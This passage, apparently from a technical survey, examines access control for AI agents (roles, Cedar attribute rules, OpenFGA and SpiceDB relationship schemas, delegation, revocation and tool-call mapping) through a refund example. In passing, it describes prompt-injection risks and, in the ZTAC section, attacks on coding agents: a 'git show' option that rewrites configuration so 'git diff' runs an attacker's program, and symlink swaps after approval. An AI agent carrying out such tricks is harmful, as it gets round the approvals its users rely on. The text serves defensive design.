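3. She assigns the support agent to it.

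The delegation role can contain only permissions that Alice holds. She can revoke the grant by removing the agent, removing the permission or deleting the role. In a variant called PBDM1, a security administrator also decides which permissions users can delegate. A company could use this to let staff delegate refunds but not changes to a customer's bank details.

PBDM's cap on permissions also has to hold after the grant. If Alice leaves the north team, the company must remove the refund permission from her delegation role, because the ordinary RBAC decision depends only on the roles the agent holds. A later model, ABDM, extends PBDM with further constraints. According to *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models* (2010), ABDM uses separate relations for who can delegate and who can receive a delegation. A company could meet condition 1 by listing the agents that may receive refund permissions.

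In ABAC, the grant is a record that the rule checks. The Cedar refund rule compares the grant's user, agent and tool with those in the request, but it doesn't compare the order, so it would accept the same grant for any order that Alice may refund. Adding `context.grant.order == resource` limits the grant to order 447.

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* makes the task itself a subject. Agents start with no permissions, and the application writes tuples for each task as it begins. One of its schemas extends a project management system as follows:

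```
define write: [task]
define can_edit: write or owner or admin from organization
```

The `or` makes the task's permission independent of the user's. Suppose Alice may read project alpha but not edit it, and the application mistakenly stores `project:alpha#write@task:7` for a task she started. A check on task 7 for `can_edit` succeeds at the first part of the rule, and the service never checks Alice's permissions. This mistake is plausible if a language model chooses the permissions from the wording of her request. The check also succeeds if Alice had the right to edit when the task began but has since lost it.

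A union can only add subjects, so it can't limit a task to its user's rights. OpenFGA therefore tells developers to check the user and the task separately.

The grant can also cover services outside the company. OpenFGA's *Authorization for Agents* notes that a company doesn't control the permission system of a service such as Slack. The company can still limit an agent to fewer tools and resources there than the agent's Slack credential permits.

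### Binding the agent to its task

A check on a task alone doesn't establish which agent is using it. OpenFGA solves this by combining an intersection with a contextual tuple. Its published schema applies the pattern to tools. Applied to the order type from the refund example, it looks like this:

```
type agent
  relations
    define task: [task]

type order
  relations
    define calling_agent: [agent]
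    define task_refund: [task] and task from calling_agent
```

When Alice makes her request, the application creates task 9 and stores two tuples:

```
order:447#task_refund@task:9
agent:support#task@task:9
```

Before the refund runs, the enforcement point sends CHECK(task:9, order:447#task_refund) with the contextual tuple `order:447#calling_agent@agent:support`. The service then evaluates both sides of the `and`:

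1. A stored tuple grants task 9 the refund on order 447, so the left side is true.
2. The contextual tuple names the support agent as the caller, and a stored tuple links task 9 to that agent. The right side is therefore also true, and the answer is *allowed*.

If a research agent tries to use task 9, the enforcement point identifies the caller as `agent:research`. No tuple links task 9 to that agent, so the check fails.

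The research agent must not supply the contextual tuple, because it could name the support agent as the caller. The enforcement point should build the tuple from a verified credential, as with other contextual tuples. It should not store the `calling_agent` tuple, because a stored tuple would satisfy the right side of the rule even when another agent was calling.

The runtime must also choose the task, by attaching the one that belongs to the current conversation. The support agent may be working on task 9 for Alice and task 10 for Bob, and both tasks are linked to it. If the language model could enter the task number, text from Bob's conversation could make it enter 9.

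The schema above doesn't mention Alice. To cover conditions 1 to 3, the company could add a relation for agents that may use a tool and another for the user who started a task, and require four checks to succeed:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| CHECK(agent:support, tool:refund#can_use) | May this agent use the refund tool? |
| CHECK(user:alice, order:447#can_refund) | May Alice refund this order? |
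| CHECK(user:alice, task:9#initiator) | Did Alice start this task? |
| CHECK(task:9, order:447#task_refund), with the calling agent | Does this task cover the refund, and does it belong to this agent? |

Auth0, which sells a managed relationship-based access control service, uses a similar schema in its post *Intent, Not Just Permissions*. Each task has an initiator and an assigned agent. The post warns that the tool permission does not depend on the initiator, so the application has to check the initiator separately.

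Another problem with Auth0's tool check is that it names the agent and not the task, so the agent's concurrent tasks share their permissions. Suppose the support agent is working on a task for Alice that includes the refund tool and a task for Bob that includes only an order lookup. If the agent attempts a refund for Bob, the initiator check succeeds because Bob started his task, and the tool check succeeds because Alice's task includes the refund tool. Naming the task in the check, as OpenFGA does, prevents this.

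OpenFGA's option for lasting approvals can mix users' permissions in a similar way. When a user chooses "always allow", its guide suggests granting the tool to `agent:1#task`, meaning every task of that agent. This works for a personal assistant, but if Alice and Bob share a support agent, Alice's choice would also cover Bob's tasks.

### Passing work to sub-agents

Suppose the support agent asks a fraud-checking agent to examine order 447 before the refund. OpenFGA describes two ways to give the fraud checker access. The application can assign task 9 to it too, which would let it issue the refund, or create a new task, say task 11, that only permits reading the order. The narrower task is safer, particularly because the fraud checker may read messages that contain injected instructions.

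However, OpenFGA's schemas do not connect task 11 to task 9, so nothing guarantees that the new task is narrower. If the support agent could choose its permissions freely, it might include sending email, which task 9 doesn't permit. For rights to shrink along a chain, each step must keep only what every earlier step also permits:

```
effective(n) = grant(1) ∩ grant(2) ∩ ... ∩ grant(n)
```

If task 9 permits reading and refunding the order, and task 11 permits reading it and sending email, the fraud checker can only read it. With relationship-based access control, the enforcement point can allow a call only if every task in the chain permits it. Cedar rules can't loop over a chain of grants, so the application would have to compute the intersection of their permissions and supply it as an attribute. In PBDM, each delegation role may contain only permissions that its owner holds, and an administrator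 can set a maximum number of delegation steps.

Ibrahim and Li store the chain in the graph, with a link from Alice to a planning agent and another from the planner to a document reader. The service follows these links to any depth, unless a company sets a limit of *K* steps by defining a separate relation for each level. But a link doesn't name a permission, so if Alice may both read and edit a folder, every agent in the chain could do both within its scope. To make the document reader read-only, a developer would have to add a condition or a separate relation. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that what counts as a narrower scope depends on the application.

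They also measured how storing delegations this way affects performance, using OpenFGA with synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 786,000 tuples, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. Adding agents, sessions and delegations raised the median time by at most 32%, but the mean more than doubled in the largest cases because some checks were much slower. Only the tests with agents included writes, which may account for part of the increase.

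### Revoking one of two paths

Suppose the support agent and a billing agent both delegate to the fraud checker, which delegates to a records agent. If the support agent withdraws its delegation, a system that revokes the whole branch below that delegation will disable the fraud checker and the records agent, even though the billing agent still authorises them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define precisely who should lose authority. They draw delegations as arrows, or edges, in a graph *G* that starts from trusted roots. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that at least one chain of arrows connects to a root. Removing edge *e* should revoke

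```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

This set contains the agents that were reachable before the removal but not after it. In the example it is empty, because the other two agents are still reachable through the billing agent. If the billing agent had never delegated to the fraud checker, the set would contain the fraud checker and the records agent.

A system can also revoke too little. If another organisation runs the records agent, a revocation that stops at the company's own registry will miss it. A system can also miss an agent when several delegations are withdrawn at once. The fraud checker gets its authority from both the support agent and the billing agent, so withdrawing only one of their delegations disables no agent, but withdrawing both should disable the fraud checker. A system that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results will leave it enabled.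 In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals that Liu and colleagues sampled.

Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Revoking the whole branch gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one organisation did so in 49.0%. In all 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another source of authority, revoking the branch disabled the agent, while VERA kept it active. These cases illustrate the definition more than they test it, since VERA keeps such agents by design and Liu and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves. Some evidence suggests that shared agents are common. Of 47 graphs extracted from open-source LangGraph applications, 31 had a step with more than one predecessor, although the graphs show control flow rather than actual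 delegations.

A central relationship graph gives the same result without additional mechanisms. When a company deletes a delegation tuple from Ibrahim and Li's graph, the next check searches the remaining links and succeeds only if another path exists. VERA is more useful when several organisations share agents without a common decision service. Each organisation signs its delegations and revocations, and the others verify them locally. Verification took about 464 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, but it runs when a revocation arrives, not on each tool call.

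An agent with a surviving path stays active, but it shouldn't continue work whose own authorization has ended. If Alice withdraws her request, the fraud checker may still serve the billing agent, but it should stop reading order 447 for her. Liu and colleagues assume that any one path is sufficient and note that authority tied to a particular path would need a different rule. Representing the tasks separately handles this more directly, because deleting the tuples for Alice's task doesn't affect the billing agent's tasks.

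### Do the criticisms of Zanzibar still apply?

Tallam makes four criticisms of relationship-based systems as they are currently specified and implemented. OpenFGA's agent schemas, as updated in August 2026, address some of these criticisms better than others.

| Criticism | What OpenFGA's schemas provide | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most schemas do not treat agents as subjects in their own right | An `agent` type that can appear wherever a user can | The application must still check the user |
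| Delegation is a static relationship | Tasks with grants of their own | Nothing makes a sub-agent's task narrower than its parent's |
| Nothing ties a workflow's accesses together or limits how an agent combines the results | A task groups the permissions for one piece of work | Each check is separate, so an agent can still combine two permitted sources |
| Permissions start and end when someone adds or deletes tuples | Grants can expire or have a limit on calls | A check doesn't affect data that the agent has already read |

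*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that Zanzibar suits stable structures such as organisational hierarchies but does not natively model delegation chains that form at run time. An application can write new delegation tuples at any moment, so the stronger part of the argument is that the chain's structure determines how much authority each agent has. A relationship check follows one subject to one resource and doesn't intersect the grants of every agent along the way. The paper proposes using Zanzibar for each party's basic permissions and a separate component to combine them along the chain, much as the enforcement point does when it requires every check to succeed.

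Tallam's standard for delegation is similar. Later access requires the initiating user's permission, but that permission alone is not sufficient. Authority must not accumulate along the chain, and the company must be able to revoke it at any point. Tallam also reports a failure on a production platform that shows why the software around the decision service matters as much as the schema. When the gateway could not connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently fell back to a login that wasn't limited to that workspace. No attacker was involved, and the developers fixed the problem by making the request fail whenever the gateway can't make that connection. An enforcement point that can't determine the task for a refund should likewise deny the call rather than fall back on the agent's own permissions.

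## How is a tool call turned into a permission question?

A permission check determines whether an action on a resource is allowed, but a tool call contains only a tool's name and its arguments. Before any of the three models can be applied, the enforcement point has to work out which action the call performs and on which resource. This is much harder for some tools than for others.

| Call | Action | Resource |
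|---|---|---|
| `refund(order=447, amount=180)` | Refund | Order 447, given as an argument |
| `slack_send_message(channel, text)` | Send a message | One of the many channels the tool can reach |
| `run_query("SELECT * FROM monthly_pay")` or `run_shell("git diff")` | Depends on the query or command | Tables, files or programs that the text does not list |

In the last row, `monthly_pay` could be a view, a stored query that reads from other tables, such as salaries and staff. Similarly, `git diff` can run another program if the repository's configuration specifies one.

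Some designs leave out the resource. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) computes the decision from the tool call (its name, parameters and context), the agent's credentials and the policy. The policy then has to interpret each tool's arguments, so a company with five tools that change orders may have to write the same restriction five times.

### Calls that include their resource

For the refund, the enforcement point only needs to know that the `order` argument identifies an order. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose that the tool's provider publish this information in the tool's description. Their draft, called COAZ, converts a call into the subject, action, resource and context of an AuthZEN request. In simplified form, the mapping for the refund tool could be:

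```
subject:   type 'user',   id token.sub
action:    name 'refund'
resource:  type 'order',  id params.arguments.order
context:   agent  token.client_id
           amount params.arguments.amount
```

The values that start with `token` come from the access token sent with the call, so the language model can't choose the user. If the provider doesn't specify an action, the enforcement point uses the tool's name.

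One call can require several checks. In the draft's example, a tool that copies a stored file needs read permission on the source and write permission on the destination. If the mapping listed only the destination check, an agent could copy a file the user isn't allowed to read into a folder the user can read.

The working group has debated whether the permission question should be about the tool or the object it acts on. Auto De Medeiros (2026), in *Updated COAZ proposal*, compares "may this subject call the tool `get_file`?" with "may this subject read the object `secret.txt`?". He prefers the second, because most MCP tools give access to systems that already have their own permissions. He accepts that a company might need both, for example to check first whether a user may use MCP at all. The refund example needs both, since condition 1 concerns the tool and condition 2 concerns the order.

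Another participant in the discussion, Martin (2026, *Updated COAZ proposal*), recommended leaving the MCP schema alone because a change would need support across MCP's software kits. The drafts announced in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) give each MCP method a default mapping, which a tool can override in its own schema. The drafts may still change before the OpenID Foundation approves a final version.

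### Permission on a tool and on its target

Permission to use a messaging tool is too broad if an agent should post in only one channel. OpenFGA distinguishes the two with separate types. A `tool` is an ability such as sending Slack messages, and a `tool_resource` is one target of it, such as a single channel. A company can grant a task the relation `can_call` on either type. The rule for a `tool_resource` also follows its link to the tool, so a task that may call the tool may use all of its targets:

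```
define can_call: [task] or can_call from tool
```

Suppose the company stores three grants:

```
tool:slack_list_channels#can_call@task:*
tool:slack_send_message#can_call@task:1
tool_resource:slack_send_message/XGA14FG#can_call@task:2
```

Every task may list the channels. Task 1 may post in any channel, while task 2 may post only in channel XGA14FG. When task 1 tries to post in that channel, the enforcement point checks the `tool_resource` and sends a contextual tuple that links it to `tool:slack_send_message`. The service finds no direct grant for task 1 on the channel, so it follows the link and finds a grant on the tool. Because the enforcement point sends the link with each check, the company doesn't have to store a tuple for every channel.

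A wrong link can grant too much access. If a bug linked the channel to `tool:slack_list_channels`, the grant to `task:*` would let every task post to that channel. The enforcement point should therefore build both the object and the link from the call it is about to forward.

OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers* starts with permission on the tool. In its example, administrators and content editors may both call `get_documents`, but only administrators have a second relation, `can_view_private_documents`. The tool checks this relation as it runs and adjusts its response. Because the relation is defined on the tool and not on each document, a role can see either all the private documents or none. For servers with many such tools, OpenFGA suggests creating separate types for the tools' resources.

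### Hiding a tool does not deny the call

An MCP server can also use permissions to decide which tools to show the model. In OpenFGA's example, the user Carl belongs to no group and may call only `get_datetime`. When Carl connects, the server requests the list of tools he may call and shows the model only `get_datetime`, so the model doesn't attempt calls that would fail.

But the model writes its calls as text, so it can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list. It might find the name in an email, or still have a list from before the user lost permission. If the server only hides the tool, the call will run. OpenFGA's *MCP Server Authorization* therefore recommends checking every call as well as filtering the list. A gateway script from Open Identity Platform (2026) does both, returning an "unknown tool" error if a client calls a hidden tool. Cedar policies in the product ToolHive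 have separate actions for listing and calling tools, according to Stacklok's *Secure-by-default authorization for MCP servers powered by ToolHive*.

A tool's presence on the list doesn't mean that a particular call to it is allowed, either. The server sends the list before the model has chosen an order to refund, so it can show Alice's agent the refund tool without deciding whether she may refund order 447.

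### Asking the application what a call needs

A call may need a resource that doesn't appear in its arguments. For example, `get_games()` has no arguments but returns every game in a player's history. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) solves this by having each application provide a *permission function*, which takes the operation's name and arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. For `get_games()`, it returns read permission on all games. For a request for calendar events from 1 to 31 January 2024, it returns read permission on that month.

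AC4A arranges resources in a hierarchy, so permission for a year also covers its months and days. It checks a call in four steps:

1. Get the needed permissions from the permission function.
2. For each action, remove the resources that the first granted permission covers.
3. Repeat this with the other granted permissions for that action.
4. Allow the call only if nothing remains for any action.

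The application also supplies the function that does the subtraction. Sharma and Grossman write that the check stays sound as long as this function never returns resources outside the original need. This condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and allow every call. The function must also keep every resource that the grants do not cover.

AC4A relies on the permission function and cannot verify it. If a calendar operation reads events until mid-February but the function reports only January, the agent can read two weeks that the user never granted. The function may also get the action wrong. Sharma and Grossman's sample function for a calendar infers the action from words such as "create" or "update" in the operation's name, and treats every other operation as a read. If a developer added an operation called `delete_event`, the function would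 require only read permission.

For agents that use a browser, AC4A maps parts of a web page to resources and hides the parts that the agent isn't allowed to see. Any part without a mapping stays visible, so a redesign of the page could expose protected data. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to write and maintain these mappings to be the system's most significant practical limitation.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two case studies, not on a benchmark. One protected the history of a tic-tac-toe game. In the other, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could see June but not July, and it could not add an event. It needed further permissions to book the flight and to read the credit card. They triggered the forbidden requests by hand, so the studies show that the checks work as designed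 but don't measure an error rate. Limits on amounts are also difficult to express in AC4A. A rule for purchases under 200 dollars would need its own type of resource, and so would the 250-dollar limit in the refund example.

### When the text does not list the resource

A permission function for `run_shell` would have to predict everything a command might do. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an attack on a coding agent whose list of approved commands included `git show` and `git diff`. `git show` normally displays a commit, but an option made it overwrite the repository's configuration, and the next `git diff` ran a program that the attacker had specified there.

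Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), decides on the object that a request will reach. The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it cannot open the project's files or the network directly, and sends its requests to a separate program called a broker. Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) to `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords:

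1. The broker follows the link to `.env` and records the file's identity on the disk.
2. It applies the policy to `.env`, which requires human approval.
3. The reviewer sees a request to read `.env`, not `config.txt`.
4. If the reviewer approves, the agent sends the request again with the approval. The broker resolves the name again and rejects the approval if it now leads to a different file.
5. The broker opens the file without following any links and compares its identity with the one it has just recorded. If they differ, the read fails.

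Without the later checks, an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then redirect the link to `.env`. An early version of ZTAC had this flaw. Seven of the eight flaws Commey found while building and testing the system were gaps between a name and the object it referred to.

The broker can't list in advance every file a program will open, so it runs each program in another sandbox with the same file rules. The operating system then checks each file as the program tries to open it. Where the broker would ask a reviewer about a file, this sandbox denies access. A company can handle database queries similarly by running them under an account with limited permissions, so that the database checks each table. However, a view may read its underlying tables with its owner's permissions, so the company also has to control access to views.

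Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, which included replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents, and with ordinary work on a small Python project.

| Configuration | Successful attacks (of 74) | Completed operations (of 46) | Completed workflows (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list, with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
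| ZTAC without the agent's sandbox | 12 | 43 | 4 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

ZTAC blocked 58 of the attacks and held 14 for review. Two attacks succeeded, assuming that reviewers approve none of the 14. Both successful attacks sent a disguised secret to a permitted address. Without the step that resolves names to files, five more attacks succeeded.

The protection also blocked three legitimate workflows, which needed to start another process, create a virtual environment, or use a form of `git commit` that ZTAC refuses. A request that did nothing took a median of 4.0 milliseconds, and programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC. The results come from one developer's prototype on macOS, and Commey tested it with scripts instead of a working agent.

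### How a poor mapping affects each model

If the mapping is poor, a role can only permit or forbid the whole tool. An agent whose role permits `run_query` can then read everything the tool's database account can read. Kodathala's gateway limits this by checking roles first and then applying attribute rules to arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients.

An attribute rule can still give an answer while testing the wrong argument. Suppose the refund tool accepts both an order number and a payment number, but the payment system uses only the payment number. A call with order 447 and a payment from another customer's order would pass condition 2, because the rule checks Alice's right to refund order 447, but the money would come from the other order. Similarly, a rule that blocks queries containing the word "salaries" would miss a query on `monthly_pay`.

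ReBAC depends most on the mapping, because a relationship check needs an object. The enforcement point could use the tool itself, `tool:run_query`, as the object, but this gives the same all-or-nothing control as a role and ignores the links between users and data. It could also require permission on the whole database, which is safer but would deny most users. If the mapping supplies the wrong object, such as order 447 in the payment example, a relationship check fails silently, just as an attribute rule does.

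Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of the resources it may access, the data it may send and the changes it may make. Someone would have to update this description whenever the tool's behaviour changes, even if its name and arguments stay the same. A company can also make the mapping easier by designing narrower tools. If it replaces `run_query` with `get_order(order)`, the enforcement point can find the resource in the arguments, but the agent can no longer run queries the developers did not anticipate.

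## How are the three models combined in one decision?

None of the three models suits all six conditions of the refund example, so designers commonly divide the decision between them. Roles set the outer limit on what an agent may do, relationships determine whether it may access a particular resource, and attribute tests cover amounts, times and other context. For Alice's refund, a role would check condition 1 (the agent's access to the refund tool), relationships would check conditions 2 and 3 (Alice's right to refund the order, and her delegation), and attribute tests would check conditions 4 to 6 (the amount, the expiry and the daily total).

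*Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes three ways to combine roles and attributes. A system can use attributes such as the time of day to choose a user's role, treat the role as one attribute among many, or let roles set the maximum permissions, which attribute rules can only reduce. In the last design, which the paper develops furthest, a user gets only the permissions allowed by both their active roles and the attribute rules. An auditor can therefore work out the most that any user could do from the roles alone.

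The combination can also be smaller than either model alone. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a company might need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules. If four of the attributes rarely change, Kuhn and colleagues would build 2⁴ = 16 roles from those and write 2⁶ = 64 rules for the rest. This works only if the same rules suit every role. Suppose clerks may issue refunds only on weekdays and supervisors only at weekends. Both roles contain the refund permission and the rules must allow it every day, so P ∩ R lets both groups issue refunds all week. To prevent this, the rules must also test the role, and the worst case returns to 16 × 64 = 1,024 rules.

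For agents, the blog tianpan.co recommends using roles to limit what an agent can ever do and attribute rules to narrow that access further. A coding agent's role would never include deleting production databases, while a rule for one task might let it read a single directory for eight minutes. Switching roles at every subtask would flood the logs and cause errors when tasks run at the same time. Many who recommend dividing the decision among all three models sell authorization systems, so they benefit if customers need more than roles. The division also has independent support, because plain relationship tuples can't compare arbitrary amounts and core RBAC doesn't represent the relation between an order and its account.

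### Conditions on relationship tuples

OpenFGA and SpiceDB let a company attach a condition to a tuple, so that the tuple counts only if the condition is true. The tuple stores some of the values the condition needs, and the caller sends the rest with each check. For example, OpenFGA's expiry condition for agent tasks is `current_time < grant_time + grant_duration`. The tuple stores the start and length of the grant, and the enforcement point sends the current time.

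According to both OpenFGA and *Caveats*, AuthZed's documentation for SpiceDB, a value stored in the tuple overrides one with the same name in the request. A caller therefore can't extend a ten-minute grant by sending a longer duration. But if the tuple has no duration, the caller's value applies, so the application has to write every limit into the tuple.

The systems differ in what they do when a value is missing.

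| System | Result when a needed value is missing | What the enforcement point should do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | An error instead of an answer | Deny the call |
| SpiceDB | A third answer, "conditional permission", with the names of the missing values | Deny the call, or check again with those values |
| Cedar | The engine ignores the rule that needed the value and reports the error | Deny the call if there was any error |

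SpiceDB's conditional answer is safer than Cedar's default when a prohibition depends on a missing value. If the value needed to block Carol is missing, SpiceDB returns a conditional answer, whereas Cedar ignores the forbid rule and may allow the refund. But code that calls SpiceDB must run the tool only on a definite yes. If it only checks that the answer is not "no permission", a conditional answer will let the call through.

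A missing value may also go unnoticed until someone writes the first conditional tuple. In OpenFGA's announcement of the feature, Bob has unconditional access to a document, so his check succeeds without the current time. Anne's access has a time limit, so the same check for her returns an error. A developer raised this problem in *Tuples with Conditions Best Practice*, a question on Auth0's community forum. People using the developer's interface could add a time limit to a tuple, and others then checked access without knowing about it. Sending the current time with every check would avoid this error.

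Netflix sponsored the work on SpiceDB's caveats because plain tuples didn't suit its applications' permissions. As AuthZed's *ABAC on SpiceDB* explains, a permission at Netflix can depend on an application's region, account and other attributes as well as its name. An earlier prototype would have required Netflix to write these attributes as relationships for each group of running servers and delete them when the group shut down. A new group whose data had not yet arrived would have lacked the permissions it needed to run. With a caveat, the tuple contains the expected region and account, and the check request supplies the application's actual region and account.

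AuthZed warns that two tuples with the same subject, relation and resource cannot both exist, even if their caveats differ. If tuples named the support agent directly, Alice could not give it one grant on order 447 for 50 dollars and another for 250. Naming a separate task in each tuple avoids this conflict.

### What Cedar's parent links can answer

Cedar combines the three models in the policy language itself. Cutler and colleagues give each entity, such as a user, team or document, a set of attributes and a list of parents, and the parent links must not form a cycle. The test `A in B` is true if B is A itself or one of A's ancestors. A single rule can therefore test both an amount and membership in a team, which works like a role.

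Parent links have no names, so they don't show whether a user is a member or a manager of a team. Cutler and colleagues solve this by creating a group for each relation. In their example, a task list has a `readers` attribute that names one team and an `editors` attribute that names another. To share the list with the interns, the application makes the readers team a parent of the interns team. The company could likewise give account 12 a `managers` group and make that group a parent of the north team. Condition 2 then becomes `context.user in resource.account.managers`.

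| Question | Can a Cedar rule answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is Alice in the managers group, however deeply the teams are nested? | Yes, with `in` |
| Is this document anywhere below a folder that Alice owns? | Yes, with `in` |
| Is Alice a direct member of the north team? | Not with `in`, which treats direct and indirect members alike |
| Is Bob somewhere above Alice in a chain of `manager` attributes? | Only up to the number of steps written in the rule |
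| Does any folder above this document have the attribute `frozen`? | No, because a rule can't loop over the folders |

The application can often rearrange its data to get around these limits. If it makes a "frozen" group the parent of every frozen folder, the last question becomes an ordinary membership test. Cutler and colleagues also rewrote OpenFGA's published Google Drive and GitHub models in Cedar, and the two systems returned the same results for randomly generated requests. They simplified the GitHub model so that only organisations, not users, could own repositories.

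Cedar doesn't fetch the graph, so the application has to decide how much of it to send. Cedar's documentation describes *level validation*, which limits how many attribute links a rule may follow. The rule for condition 2 needs two levels, because it reads the order to find the account and then the account to find its managers. The application can therefore fetch the data for the entities in the request, then for every entity their attributes refer to. The `in` test also needs the full list of groups above Alice, but this doesn't add a level.

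That list can become too long. Amazon Verified Permissions, AWS's hosted Cedar service, allows a principal or resource at most 99 parents, counted across all levels (AWS, *EntityItem*). If Alice were the principal and her team managed 99 accounts, the team and the 99 managers groups would give her 100 parents. Storing the managing team on each account and testing whether Alice is in that team avoids the extra groups.

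### Two engines in sequence

A company can also keep the models in separate engines and require both to allow the call. Amazon's AgentCore shows why this may be necessary. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, policies there can read claims from the user's token, such as a role, and the tool's input, such as an amount. A company can't define new entity types, so a policy has no way to find out which account owns order 447. The refund tool could ask a relationship service before it pays:

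1. The gateway's Cedar policy tests the user's role and the amount. If it denies the call, the process stops.
2. The tool asks OpenFGA whether Alice may refund order 447.
3. The tool issues the refund only if OpenFGA allows it. An error or a timeout counts as a denial.

The advantage is that each engine does what it was designed for, and a missing answer blocks the refund, but exceptions need changes in both engines. If the company decides that finance staff may refund any order, it has to add them to both the graph and the Cedar policy. Putting a general policy engine inside the relationship service would avoid the second request, but the SpiceDB community rejected this. AuthZed reports that it considered integrating Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, and concluded that this strayed too far from Zanzibar's promise of scale with strong consistency.

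### The whole refund decision

Conditions on tuples make it possible to write all six refund conditions in one OpenFGA schema. The types *user*, *team* and *account* stay as they were, and the rest looks like this, with amounts in whole dollars:

```
type role
  relations
    define member: [agent]

type tool
  relations
    define can_use: [role#member]

type task
  relations
    define initiator: [user]

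type agent
  relations
    define task: [task]

type order
  relations
    define account: [account]
    define blocked: [user]
    define can_refund: manager from account but not blocked
    define calling_agent: [agent]
    define task_refund: [task with refund_grant] and task from calling_agent

condition refund_grant(
    grant_time: timestamp, grant_duration: duration,
    max_amount: int, daily_cap: int,
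    current_time: timestamp, amount: int, total_today: int) {
  current_time < grant_time + grant_duration &&
  amount <= max_amount &&
  total_today <= daily_cap
}
```

The first line of the test is OpenFGA's expiry condition. OpenFGA's example schema offers expiry and a call limit as alternatives. A tuple can have only one condition, so a grant that needs several tests has to combine them in one expression. The example schema also accepts a task with no condition, which would make the grant unlimited. The refund schema accepts only `task with refund_grant`, so OpenFGA would reject a tuple without the limits.

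| Condition | Stored in the graph | Supplied for this call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | The agent's role, and the role's access to the refund tool | The agent's verified identity |
| 2. Order | Alice's team, the account it manages, and the order's account | Alice's verified identity, and the order number from the call |
| 3. Delegation | Alice as initiator of task 9, and the task's grant for order 447 | The task that the runtime attached to the conversation |
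| 4. Amount | The 250-dollar limit | 180 dollars, from the call |
| 5. Expiry | A grant made at 14:00 for one hour | 14:30, from the enforcement point's clock |
| 6. Daily total | The 1,000-dollar limit | 820 dollars, from a ledger outside OpenFGA |

The enforcement point decides the refund as follows:

1. It fixes the order and the amount so that they can't change after the check. It also rejects amounts of zero or less, since a negative refund would lower the day's total.
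2. It sends CHECK(agent:support, tool:refund#can_use). The agent's role makes this true.
3. It sends CHECK(user:alice, order:447#can_refund). Alice's team manages the account, so this is true.
4. It sends CHECK(user:alice, task:9#initiator), which is true because Alice started the task.
5. It tells the ledger to add 180 dollars to today's total for task 9. The total was 640, and the ledger returns 820.
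6. It sends CHECK(task:9, order:447#task_refund), with the support agent as the calling agent and the three values 14:30, 180 and 820. All three tests pass, so this check is also true.
7. It runs the refund. If step 6 had failed, it would have told the ledger to subtract the 180 dollars.

If Alice withdraws task 9's refund permission, the change takes effect when the application deletes the tuple that grants it. If the ledger is unavailable, the enforcement point has no total to send and must deny the call.

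### Who keeps the count?

OpenFGA doesn't keep a running total. Its published call limit, `current_tool_count < max_tool_calls`, compares a stored maximum with a count that the caller sends. A limit of four calls a day would keep a task's refunds within 1,000 dollars, because no refund can exceed 250 dollars. But it would also block a fifth refund of 20 dollars, so the refund schema compares a sum of money instead of a number of calls.

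A refund total supplied by the caller is reliable only if parallel calls can't use the same one. The ledger ensures this by adding the requested amount and returning the new total in one indivisible step before the check. Each total includes every earlier reservation, so approved refunds can't exceed 1,000 dollars in total. However, this method can deny a valid call. If refunds have reached 800 dollars, a 250-dollar request raises the total to 1,050 and fails. A 180-dollar request that arrives before the ledger reverses the 250 dollars also fails, although it would have brought the total to only 980. The enforcement point can retry such a call.

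SpiceDB's third answer can reduce the number of these temporary reservations. The enforcement point first sends the check without the total. If the grant has expired, SpiceDB answers no, and the enforcement point doesn't need the ledger. The enforcement point reserves the money and checks again only if SpiceDB reports that the total is the only missing value.

AgentCore's temporal policies keep the history in the engine, so the caller doesn't supply a count. Timing can still cause problems. One of AWS's example rules limits an approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has *completed* since the approval. Two transfers that start together could both pass, because neither has completed yet. AWS also warns that the engine records a response shortly after the call completes, so the engine may deny a transfer that an agent sends immediately after its approval.

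### What combining the models costs

A combined decision draws on facts from several places, which for the refund are the graph, the call, the clock and the ledger. To find out why a refund went through, an investigator needs the relationships at the time of the decision and the values that the enforcement point sent. The graph doesn't record those values, so the enforcement point has to log them.

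The company also has to decide where to store each limit. With the schema above, every grant contains its own limit of 250 dollars, so Alice can give one task a lower limit than another. But if the company lowers its general limit to 200 dollars, existing grants still allow 250 until someone rewrites their tuples. A general limit is easier to change if it is a fixed number in the condition or in a Cedar rule.

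Conditions make access harder to review. When OpenFGA introduced conditions, its Expand operation ignored them, so an expired grant looked the same as a current one. SpiceDB's schema validation tool marks a subject as conditional but doesn't evaluate the condition, even when the tuple contains every value the condition needs. Reviewers can still use roles to find the outer limit of access if no other part of the policy can grant more.

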